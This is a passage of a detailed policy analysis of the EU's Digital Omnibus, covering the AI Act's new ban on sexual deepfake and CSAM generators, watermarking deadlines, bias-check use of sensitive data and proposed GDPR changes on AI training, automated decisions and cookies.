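Article 60 of the original Act allowed companies to test Annex III systems in real conditions outside a sandbox before selling them. Parliament and Council accepted the Commission's plan to extend the article to products covered by Section A of Annex I. For example, a lift manufacturer could now test an AI door control in an occupied building if the authority approves its testing plan and the people taking part give informed consent. Such a test can normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length.

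For Section B products, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A country that wants to allow them must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The manufacturer must then agree on a testing plan with the competent authority and comply with sector law. The robot's maker might therefore be able to test it this way in Germany but not in Poland.

The frameworks must include most of Article 60's safeguards, such as informed consent and qualified supervision, but they can omit the condition that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions. A car or robot arm could hardly meet that condition, since nobody can reverse a collision. Consent is therefore more important, but a factory worker may find it hard to refuse a test that the employer has agreed to host.

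## The ban on sexual deepfake tools and the date for marking AI content

Most of the amending regulation delays or eases duties, but it also adds a ban. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibition. Providers of older generative systems have had to mark their output as artificial since the same day, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

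### How the ban entered the package

"Nudifier" apps replace the clothes in a photo of a person with a synthetic naked body. They became popular in 2017, and people have downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times, according to Euronews (2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) cites research that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women.

The biggest scandal came in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, generated large numbers of sexualised deepfakes, including some of children. The company involved was much larger than the usual app makers. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that this probably drew the most public attention to the problem so far.

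In January, members of Parliament from five political groups, from the centre-right EPP to The Left, signed a call for a ban, Sumsub (2026) reported. One of them, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, argued that police investigations after the damage was done could not prevent abuse on this scale. EU law had dealt with deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. McNamara, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said the omnibus was an opportunity to close a perceived "lacuna in the law", according to Euronews. The omnibus was also convenient because it already amended the AI Act and had to pass before August.

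Statement's *EU crackdown on ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reported that the text Parliament's committees adopted on 18 March included the ban. By April the negotiators were discussing how to word a ban rather than whether to have one. According to the European Parliament, McNamara said after the final vote in June that he was proud Parliament had "fought for the ban".

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent must be explicit and specific to that use of AI. Agreeing to a nude photo shoot, for example, does not count as consent to an AI video made from the pictures.

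The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 12 that "realistic" refers to the person and not the scene. A lifelike naked body on the surface of the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. Several other kinds of material are outside the ban:

- partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity
- nudes that do not depict an identifiable person
- edits that leave the exposure and the sexual activity in an existing picture unchanged, such as a new background
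- medical images made with the patient's consent, or without it in an emergency if the patient cannot consent

The first of these exclusions is awkward given the ban's history. Some of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, which the AI Act may allow if they reveal no intimate parts. The women shown would then have to rely on other laws, such as those protecting their privacy or their right to their own image.

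Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. The only exception is for people who have a recognised right under national law to produce it, such as police investigating a crime. There is no exception for harmless edits. Recital 13 also mentions developers who attack their own systems to test the safeguards. Because the exception depends on national law, such a test might be lawful in one member state but not in another.

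### When a provider breaks the ban

Almost any capable image generator could produce a naked body, so a ban on every system with that ability would have covered much of the industry. Article 5(1a) limits the ban on placing a system on the market or putting it into service to two cases. In the first, producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose. The second case has two conditions:

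1. The system's design, training or functions make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

| System | Does the provider break the ban? |
|---|---|
| App that undresses anyone in an uploaded photo | Yes, because of its purpose |
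| General image generator with effective filters | No, as long as the provider also corrects misuse |
| General image generator without safeguards | Yes, if users can repeatedly obtain such images without significant modification |
| Openly released image model | Depends on its safeguards and on how much work it takes to remove them |

Consent has to come from the person in the picture, so a nudifier cannot avoid the ban by having users tick a box to confirm that they have permission. Under recital 12, providers of tools intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. An app that lets adult performers generate pictures of themselves could remain legal if it verifies who they are.

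For a general image generator, the recital lists possible safeguards, including removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, and scanning finished pictures. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude pictures of a person, but users can get around the blocks, as Köver notes. That does not necessarily put either company in breach, because the recital treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

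The article itself, however, requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A filter that stops 99 of 100 attempts sufficiently reduces the likelihood, at least in ordinary language, but on a service with millions of users it may still let through thousands of images. Articles take precedence over recitals, so a strict authority could argue that such a filter is not enough. The provider would answer that the article also calls the safeguards "reasonable", which implies they need not be perfect.

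According to Köver, the ban on a general system covers only the part that generates the prohibited content, so a provider with a weak filter does not have to withdraw its whole product. For example, a chatbot developer could switch off the editing of photos of real people and keep the rest.

### The dispute over open models

Openly released models are the hardest case, because anyone can download them, run them on their own computer and change them. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, warned against making developers of these models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It feared this would paralyse open research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

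Parliament and Council took this concern into account. In Köver's reading, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, has created a new system and is liable for it. The original developer must still respond to reported misuse, but recital 12 requires only measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The developer can't recall copies from thousands of private computers, so it might only be able to improve the next version.

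How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a "significant" technical modification. Deleting one line of code to turn off a filter hardly qualifies, so a developer who relied on such a filter may have broken the ban. If the user has to retrain the model on pornographic images, the developer has a much better defence. Many cases will be in between, such as when a user downloads a small add-on file that a stranger has trained and put online.

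The ban applies to AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only a model could therefore argue that it has not placed a system on the market. The person who builds a nudifier from the model would then be the provider.

### Users and fines

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to produce the prohibited material. An advertising agency may therefore keep using a generator with poor safeguards to make pictures of shoes, and it is not liable if the generator produces a nude by accident.

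A pupil who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude is not using it professionally, and so is not a deployer. The AI Act therefore does not punish the pupil, and such cases are left to criminal law, even though they helped make these apps notorious. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise publishing such fakes if doing so is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

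Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, the Act's usual maximum for prohibited practices. The lower figure applies to SMEs, so a nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which it might accept as a business expense. An order to take the app off the market would hurt it more, if an authority can find the operator.

### The first days of the ban

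When the ban took effect on 2 December, companies had only draft guidelines, which the European Commission published that day and is accepting comments on until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The amending regulation had entered into force just over four months earlier. By contrast, Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules by sixteen months partly because guidance was missing.

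The different treatment is reasonable for dedicated nudifiers, whose operators don't need guidelines to know what their product does. It is harder on developers of general generators, who have to judge for themselves which safeguards are "adequate". But their systems can do serious harm in the meantime, and developers can reduce their legal risk by blocking more than the law requires.

On the first day the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. It used the Digital Services Act for this, since app stores and search engines generally do not make the apps they list. Going through these companies is probably the quickest way to reduce access, because users often find these tools mainly through app stores. The requests are only for information and do not require anyone to remove an app.

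NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU.

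Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The authorities can hardly complete a case in a day, so one afternoon is too short to judge them. But the result shows that most of these operators did not shut down voluntarily, so the ban's effect will depend on enforcement.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the AI Office handles systems such as Grok, whose developer also made the underlying model. In June a national communications regulator said that the division of responsibilities was not yet fully settled, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received more than 40 new posts for its tasks under the Act, Köver reports, citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel. Ireland's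 AI Office will matter because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, but it is only five months old. The Commission points out that victims can also enforce the ban directly in court, so they do not have to wait for any of these authorities.

### The shorter grace period for marking

On the day the ban began, Virkkunen said that removing deepfake nudes afterwards, or being transparent about them, was "not nearly enough". For other AI content, such as a fake recording of a politician, transparency is still the Act's main remedy.

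Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The mark might be an invisible watermark in the pixels or information attached to the file. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as correcting a photo's brightness, are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the other transparency rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

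Providers of systems on the market before that date received more time. The Commission had proposed giving them until 2 February 2027, but Parliament and Council agreed on an earlier deadline of 2 December 2026, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. An image generator launched in June 2026 could therefore produce unmarked pictures until December, but one launched in September had to mark them from the start.

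Recital 38 says older systems needed a transition so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market, but it does not explain why four months were enough when the Commission had proposed six. Parliament had asked for 2 November 2026 in its March position, so the final date looks like a compromise, much closer to Parliament's date than to the Commission's.

There were good reasons for a shorter period. Providers had known about the duty since 2024, and the exemption covered every generator that was popular in the summer of 2026. While those systems could leave their output unmarked, a newspaper checking a suspicious picture could not conclude anything from a missing mark. The Grok scandal had also made it harder to defend giving image generator makers more time.

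The grace period covered only this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An advertising agency that published a deepfake of an actor in October 2026 had to label it visibly, even if the generator did not yet add a machine-readable mark. Since 2 December, a provider that fails to mark its output has risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whether its system is old or new, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

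### A code of practice with limited legal effect

The Act does not specify which kind of watermark to use or how well it must survive a screenshot. A code of practice is meant to provide that detail. The Commission published a first draft in December 2025 and planned to complete the code by June 2026. In May it was still consulting on guidelines for all the transparency duties, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers of new systems therefore had little time to adapt to either document before August.

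Under the 2024 Act, the Commission could approve the code through an implementing act. Under the amending regulation, it instead assesses whether following the code is adequate to comply with the marking and labelling duties, and must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. If it finds the code inadequate, it can still adopt binding common rules through an implementing act.

Parliament and Council justified the change by the code's limited legal effect, since it creates no presumption of conformity, unlike a harmonised standard. Even so, a provider that follows a code the Commission considers adequate has a strong argument if an authority questions its watermark.

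## Sensitive data for bias checks and the proposed changes to the GDPR

A company that wants to check whether its AI system disadvantages an ethnic minority has to know who in its test data belongs to that minority. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from using such information. Since the summer of 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed many more companies to use it to find and correct bias. The Commission also proposed amending the GDPR in the data omnibus, COM(2025) 837, but Parliament and Council have not yet begun to negotiate those changes with each other.

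### Why a bias check needs restricted data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The maker of the CV-screening tool can therefore compare the scores of men and women under the ordinary rules, but needs an exception to compare applicants with and without a disability.

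Leaving ethnic origin out of a model does not prevent ethnic bias. A credit-scoring model may learn that people in certain postcodes repay less often, and so give lower scores to a minority that mostly lives there. The lender cannot measure this effect unless it knows which applicants belong to the minority.

Consent is one of the exceptions, but it works badly for bias checks. People who agree to reveal their origin may differ from those who refuse, which would distort the result. Someone who urgently needs a loan may also feel unable to refuse, and consent under pressure is not valid.

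The 2024 Act contained an exception for bias checks in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. It was also in the part of the Act that the European Parliament and Council postponed, so providers of Annex III systems could not have used it before December 2027, by which time their systems must comply. Parliament and Council therefore moved the exception to Article 4a, which already applies. They explain in recital 9 that providers should be able to look for bias while they prepare for the high-risk requirements.

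| Who may use sensitive data to find and correct bias? | AI Act of 2024 | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No | Yes |

For the companies in the last two rows, the suspected bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. A biased scoring tool could keep whole groups from using a public service.

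Deployers often have better data for such a check than providers. The supermarket chain that uses the CV-screening tool has thousands of applicants, while the software company that sells it has few. Article 4a forbids the chain from passing applicants' sensitive data to the software company, but the chain can now run the check itself and report the overall result.

Deployers do not have to make such checks, and some may prefer not to. If the chain finds that its tool disadvantages a minority, a rejected applicant could use that finding against the chain in court. From 2 December 2027, however, Article 10 will require providers of Annex III systems to examine their data for bias.

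### A lender checks its model for ethnic bias

Suppose a bank has developed its own credit-scoring model and suspects that the model disadvantages an ethnic minority. The bank takes 5,000 applications from the past year and estimates each applicant's ethnic origin from their name and place of birth. These estimates count as sensitive data, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

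The bank then compares applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment records. The model approves 71% of the majority group but 58% of the minority group. The analysts trace most of the difference to the postcode, so they remove the postcode from the model and repeat the test. The model now approves 69% of the minority group.

To do this lawfully, the bank has to meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1):

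| Condition | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot effectively do the job | First tries average figures for each district and finds that they do not reveal the bias |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replaces names with codes and keeps the file apart from its customer records |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls and a duty of confidentiality | Gives access to two named analysts and logs each use |
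| (d) No access for other parties | Does not send the file to an outside consultant |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Deletes the estimates after the second test |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Adds them to the records it already keeps under the GDPR |

The fourth condition could be difficult for smaller lenders that have no analysts and would normally hire a specialist. It is also unclear whether a cloud company that only stores the file counts as another party. The GDPR generally distinguishes such service providers from third parties, but Article 4a uses the broader term "other parties".

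The fifth condition protects applicants but makes long-term monitoring harder. If the bank retrains its model a year later, it has to estimate the applicants' origin again, because it has deleted the first estimates. It also cannot easily tell whether a new result is due to a change in the model or a different way of estimating origin.

Article 4a lifts only the ban on processing sensitive data. To run the check, the bank still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a legitimate interest in lending fairly, and it must meet the GDPR's other requirements.

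### From "necessary" to "strictly necessary"

The 2024 Act allowed the use of sensitive data only where it was "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. The Commission's proposal required only that it be "necessary". According to SCL, the Council's mandate of March 2026 restored the stricter standard, as the data protection authorities had urged in their January opinion on the AI part of the omnibus. The final text applies the stricter standard to everyone who uses Article 4a.

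The one-word difference matters because the stricter standard also limits how much sensitive data a company may use. Under either standard, the company must show that no other data will do. If 5,000 applications are enough to reveal the gap reliably, the bank has no good reason to estimate the origin of all 100,000 applicants. A suspicion of ethnic bias would not justify collecting their health data either.

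The stricter wording matters more because many more companies can now use the exception. Under the 2024 Act, a shop that used a chatbot could not have relied on the exception. Now it could, but only if it had serious grounds to suspect a harmful bias. This condition should prevent companies from using bias checks as a pretext for building profiles of their customers.

### What the data omnibus would change

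Article 4a permits the deliberate use of sensitive data for one purpose. The data omnibus goes much further, because it would amend rules that apply to almost every organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. These are the changes that matter most for AI or have caused the most dispute:

| Subject | Rule today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information about an identified or identifiable person | Not personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person |
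| AI development | Companies can rely on legitimate interest if they pass a balancing test | A new Article 88c expressly recognises this basis for developing and operating AI |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | No specific exception | An exception for developers that try to avoid such data and remove what they find |
| Fully automated decisions | Allowed if necessary for a contract, among other cases | Can be "necessary" even if a human could make the decision |
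| Access requests | Companies may refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests | They may also refuse if someone abuses the right for purposes other than data protection |
| Data breaches | Report to the authority within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Report within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |
| Consent banners | Websites need consent for most cookies | More exceptions, fewer repeated questions and automatic signals from browsers |

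The European Commission described the amendments as technical and promised to preserve the standard of fundamental rights. It acknowledged that most stakeholders considered the GDPR balanced and sound, but said that some smaller companies and associations with low-risk data found certain duties hard to meet. That reason fits the changes to breach reports better than the change on AI training, which mostly benefits companies that handle huge amounts of data.

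### What counts as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so if the definition of personal data were narrower, the GDPR would no longer cover some information at all. The Commission wanted to make the definition depend on who holds the data. It based this change on the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* of September 2025.

In that case the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced the authors' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such pseudonymised data can be personal for the agency, which has the key to the codes, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the authors.

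A hospital might replace patients' names with codes and give their X-rays to a developer of diagnostic AI. Under the Commission's definition, the GDPR would not apply to the developer's use of the images if the developer could not reasonably identify the patients. The patients would then have no right under the GDPR to find out what the developer held about them or to have it delete their images.

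Taylor Wessing considers the change consistent with the Court's reasoning but notes that it goes further by writing this approach into the GDPR. The change also departs from the case law on one point. Under the Commission's wording, the X-rays would not become personal data for the developer merely because a later recipient could identify the patients. But the Court treats data as personal when a company passes them to somebody who has the means to identify the people, so the claim that the Commission was only codifying the judgment is not quite right.

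This change was a main target of the data protection authorities' joint opinion on the data omnibus, adopted in February 2026. They recommended that the definition state what personal data is "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP. They also opposed a new Article 41a, which would have let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data are no longer personal. In their view, the Commission should not decide the scope of data protection law by implementing act.

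European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, wanted legislators to reject the new definition altogether. It warned in its position paper on the GDPR changes (EDRi, 2026) that companies holding the same data would follow different legal rules. A patient might then have rights against the hospital but not against the developer, and would find it hard to know which companies still had to answer her requests.

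Many companies wanted the change because they could share and analyse coded data more easily if the recipient did not have to comply with the GDPR. The governments deleted the new definition in their first compromise text, dated 20 February 2026. Business federations from 11 countries then objected in an open letter, arguing that the deletion would undermine some of the package's most important simplifications (D9+ business federations, 2026). The law firm Noerr also considers a definition that depends on who holds the data the right approach in principle.

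In the same compromise text, the governments deleted Article 41a. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*, they had effectively rejected the Commission's main simplifications. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called this a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*.

The Council's negotiating mandate of October 2026 also keeps the existing definition, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council wants new rules on pseudonymisation to make AI training easier, with technical and legal guidance from the European Data Protection Board. An earlier draft of the mandate, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), placed these rules in a new Article 29a. The draft included a paragraph on data that a company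 passes to someone who can identify the people concerned, which is the case where the Commission's definition differed from the Court's.

### Personal data as training material

A developer that trains a language model on web pages collects personal data about millions of people and cannot realistically ask each of them for consent. Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It applies if the developer has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can meet this test, depending on the case.

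The Commission's Article 88c would have confirmed this in law. It kept the balancing test and added safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. Industry supported a single EU-wide basis for AI training because national authorities can reach different conclusions about the same model. But even some lawyers who advise companies were unconvinced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* cites Lokke Moerel of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's AI changes create more problems than they solve.

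The governments first rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they explicitly opposed it in their second compromise, of 15 April 2026. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and its draft restored the article, according to noyb's *KI*, a comment on a leaked version. The October mandate contains it as Article 88bis.

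noyb, the privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In noyb's *AI*, it argues that companies' commercial interest in AI would now generally prevail over people's right to data protection. A developer could use a chat message from fifteen years ago, even if its author had never been a customer. noyb also expects the change to favour large American companies, because few European competitors have comparable data or capital.

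According to noyb, the Council's text refers to the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR and to companies' general duty to take protective measures, which would apply anyway. The Article 21 right would be weaker than the unconditional right to object in the Commission's proposal, since people normally have to give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can sometimes refuse.

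noyb's claim that processing for AI would become lawful automatically probably goes too far. Rudl reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, and its balancing test can still go against the company. The risk is subtler. If the GDPR expressly names AI development as a legitimate interest, an authority may find it harder to conclude that a particular developer has gone too far, for example by copying teenagers' posts from a social network.

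A right to object also helps only if people can use it in time. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a model after training. The right would therefore work best if developers announced their plans well in advance. Many people whose data was scraped from the open web would never see such an announcement.

### Sensitive data left in a training set

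Training data from the web also contain sensitive information that the developer does not need, such as forum posts about cancer treatment. Article 4a does not cover these data, because the developer is not using them to look for bias. Legitimate interest does not lift the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR either, so a developer of a large model can hardly avoid legal risk.

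The Commission proposed a new exception, Article 9(2)(k), so as not to hinder AI disproportionately. The developer would have to:

- take effective measures to avoid collecting sensitive data
- remove such data when it finds them
- prevent the model from using or revealing them if removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model

A developer could therefore keep a model that had memorised a patient's diagnosis if it reliably stopped the model from repeating or using the diagnosis. A developer that needed the diagnoses, for instance to train a medical system, could not use this exception and would have to rely on an existing one, such as explicit consent.

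This rule is more practical than an absolute ban, which developers of large models could not meet. Its weakness is that developers must remove sensitive data only once they identify it, so a developer that searches less thoroughly has less to remove. Whether the exception protects people depends on how strictly authorities judge the measures that developers take before and during training.

The Council kept the idea, and White reports that its mandate adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training and in biometric verification, where a person proves their identity with a fingerprint or face. The Commission had proposed an exception for biometric verification if the person alone controls the process, such as a face scan that never leaves their phone. That exception would not let a shop search its camera images for known faces.

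### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions in only a few cases, including when they are necessary to enter into or perform a contract. An authority could argue that an online lender does not need to automate its decisions if an employee could review the applications. For legal certainty, the Commission wanted to let the lender automate its decisions even if a human could make them. If several systems worked equally well, the lender would have to use the least intrusive one.

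The change could also help an employer that wants a program to reject applicants without human involvement. An employer with 5,000 applications for ten jobs might argue that automatic rejection is necessary to enter into the employment contracts, even though recruiters could read the CVs. Applicants would still have the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but that right is less useful to a person who receives a standard rejection and does not know that no human has read her application.

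If Parliament and Council relaxed Article 22 of the GDPR before the AI Act's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, applicants would lose part of their existing protection during the delay, and the delay would be harder to defend.

Industry wanted to keep the amendment. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi opposed it and welcomed the governments' decision to drop it from their first compromise. A joint draft report by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees also largely preserves the current safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

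### Access requests

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company what personal data it holds about them. The Commission argued that some people abuse this right. Its examples include a person who tries to provoke a refusal to claim compensation, and another who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Under its proposal, companies could refuse such requests or charge a fee. They would also need less evidence to show that a request was excessive, and very broad requests would count as excessive.

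The Commission would treat people's use of the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data" as abuse. Few people would defend requests that amount to blackmail, but the wording is disputed because people often have other purposes. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain a free copy of his dental records without giving reasons, even though he wanted it for a possible claim against his dentist.

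Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. She reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the data omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights. A company accused of unfair treatment could respond to a data request by citing the dispute and calling the request abusive.

The same could happen to a rejected job applicant. If she asks an employer for her score from a CV-screening tool, she is probably trying to find out whether she has a discrimination claim, not checking that her data is accurate. The employer might refuse her request for that reason. She would then lose a way to get evidence before the AI Act gives her a right to an explanation. Legislators could avoid this by treating only dishonest requests as abuse and expressly protecting requests people make to enforce other rights.

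The Commission also proposed to exempt some small businesses from telling people what they already know about how their data is used. A plumber, for example, would not have to tell a customer that he needs her address to repair her boiler. The exemption would not cover employment, so the supermarket chain would still have to inform its applicants.

### Breach notification

A company that loses personal data must currently tell the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people concerned if the risk is high. The Commission proposed that companies report a breach to the authority only when the risk is high, and that they have 96 hours to do so. It argued that this would reduce paperwork and that authorities would still receive the reports that mattered. The data protection authorities supported both changes.

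If a shop accidentally emailed one customer's order to another, it would probably no longer have to report the mistake. If thieves stole a bank's file on applicants' ethnic origin, the bank would still have to report it because the risk would be high. In both cases, the company would have to document what happened.

The drawback is that the company decides whether the risk is high. A company that wants to avoid attention may decide that it is not, and the authority can check that decision only if it hears of the breach some other way. The Commission therefore asked the European Data Protection Board to prepare a common list of high-risk cases, which would leave companies less discretion.

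The Commission also wanted companies to report data breaches and cyber incidents through a single EU portal, because one attack can require several reports under different laws. The governments prefer national portals, according to White, because they can account for differences in national law. A company with customers in one country would still have one place to report, but one that operates across the EU might gain less from the reform.

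### Consent banners

The rules on cookies come from the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a website stores or reads information on a user's device, with narrow exceptions. The Commission wanted to move the rules for personal data into the GDPR, as Articles 88a and 88b. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* lists four uses that Article 88a would allow without consent: transmitting a communication, providing a service that the user has requested, producing aggregated audience statistics and keeping the service or device secure. If a user refused consent, the website would have to wait at least six months before asking again.

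Article 88b would have gone further by letting users set their choice once, for example in the browser, and requiring websites to respect it once technical standards existed. News media would have been exempt, because the Commission did not want to endanger the advertising income that pays for independent journalism. That exemption would have left many banners in place, since people visit news sites often.

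According to Rudl, this was the only part of the package that civil society groups welcomed. The data protection authorities also supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue. Germany and France opposed the automatic signal and warned that it could harm the European economy. Many websites depend on personalised advertising, and most users would probably refuse tracking if they could do so with a single click.

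The Council's mandate drops the signal and leaves cookies in the ePrivacy Directive. It adds to the list of uses that need no consent, and it would bar websites from asking again for four months after a user accepts or refuses. Users would see fewer banners but would still have to answer each website separately. Rudl notes that some tracking would also become easier, because audience measurement would no longer require consent.

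### Why the data omnibus moved more slowly

The Commission published both proposals on the same day, but the AI part became law eight months later. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) explains that the legislators treated the AI part separately because companies needed to know the new deadlines before August 2026. The data omnibus had no comparable deadline, and if the talks fail, the GDPR stays as it is.

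The data omnibus is also broader. It would merge several laws on data sharing, and the Council's June draft changed fourteen articles of the GDPR. By then, the governments had discussed the text at seven working group meetings, and the Cypriot presidency had presented five compromises. The hardest remaining issues were trade secrets, cookies and incident reports, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Training AI on personal data was not among them, so the Irish presidency made a large change when it brought that provision back.

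| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes the data omnibus |
| 11 February 2026 | Data protection authorities adopt their joint opinion |
| 20 February 2026 | The first Council compromise deletes the new definition of personal data |
| 15 April 2026 | The second Council compromise rejects Article 88c |
| 22 June 2026 | Cyprus submits a draft mandate to the governments' ambassadors |
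| 25 June 2026 | Parliament's committees publish their joint draft report |
| 21 October 2026 | The Council agrees its mandate under the Irish presidency |
| February 2027 | Parliament expects to adopt its position |

Several governments complained that the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment of the automatic cookie signal. Rudl reports that Germany joined Austria and Estonia in voting against the final mandate, partly because it had wanted such an assessment. noyb still counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision, so Germany's vote against the whole text does not mean that it opposed every part.

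The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the mandate as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incidents. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the Irish foreign minister, Helen McEntee, promised high standards of privacy as well as less work for companies. The mandate does not change anything for companies or users yet.

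Parliament has to reconcile two committees with different priorities. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts, according to noyb's *Ranking*. In March 2026 the EU's heads of state and government asked for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of the year, but Parliament's timetable for the data omnibus runs too late to meet that deadline.

The AI part took four months from the first trilogue to its entry into force. At that pace, the GDPR changes could take effect in June 2027 at the earliest, but the negotiators will have more to settle and no August deadline to meet. Until then, AI developers have to justify their use of personal data under the current GDPR, and applicants can still request their data without giving a reason.

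## The dispute over simplification and deregulation

The Commission called its package simplification. Many civil society groups, trade unions and consumer organisations called it deregulation, while some business groups and legal scholars thought it changed too little. Each side can find support for its view in the adopted AI law, which keeps the requirements for high-risk systems almost the same as in 2024 but delays their start and weakens several related duties.

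### What the Commission promised

According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), companies would spend less time on compliance and more on innovation, while Europe kept its highest standards of fundamental rights and safety. Virkkunen made the same promise when she presented the package, and she justified a delay by pointing to the late standards and guidelines. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, emphasised the benefits to business, speaking of "a more favourable business environment", Eunews (2025) reported.

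The Commission had political backing for simplification. On 23 October 2025, four weeks before the proposal, the EU's heads of state and government asked it for new simplification packages, including one on digital law. In September, Parliament had also asked for simpler rules, provided they did not weaken digital rights or consumer protection. Many governments wanted the AI Office to take over more supervision because they lacked money and specialists, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that accompanied the proposals.

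### Businesses that wanted more

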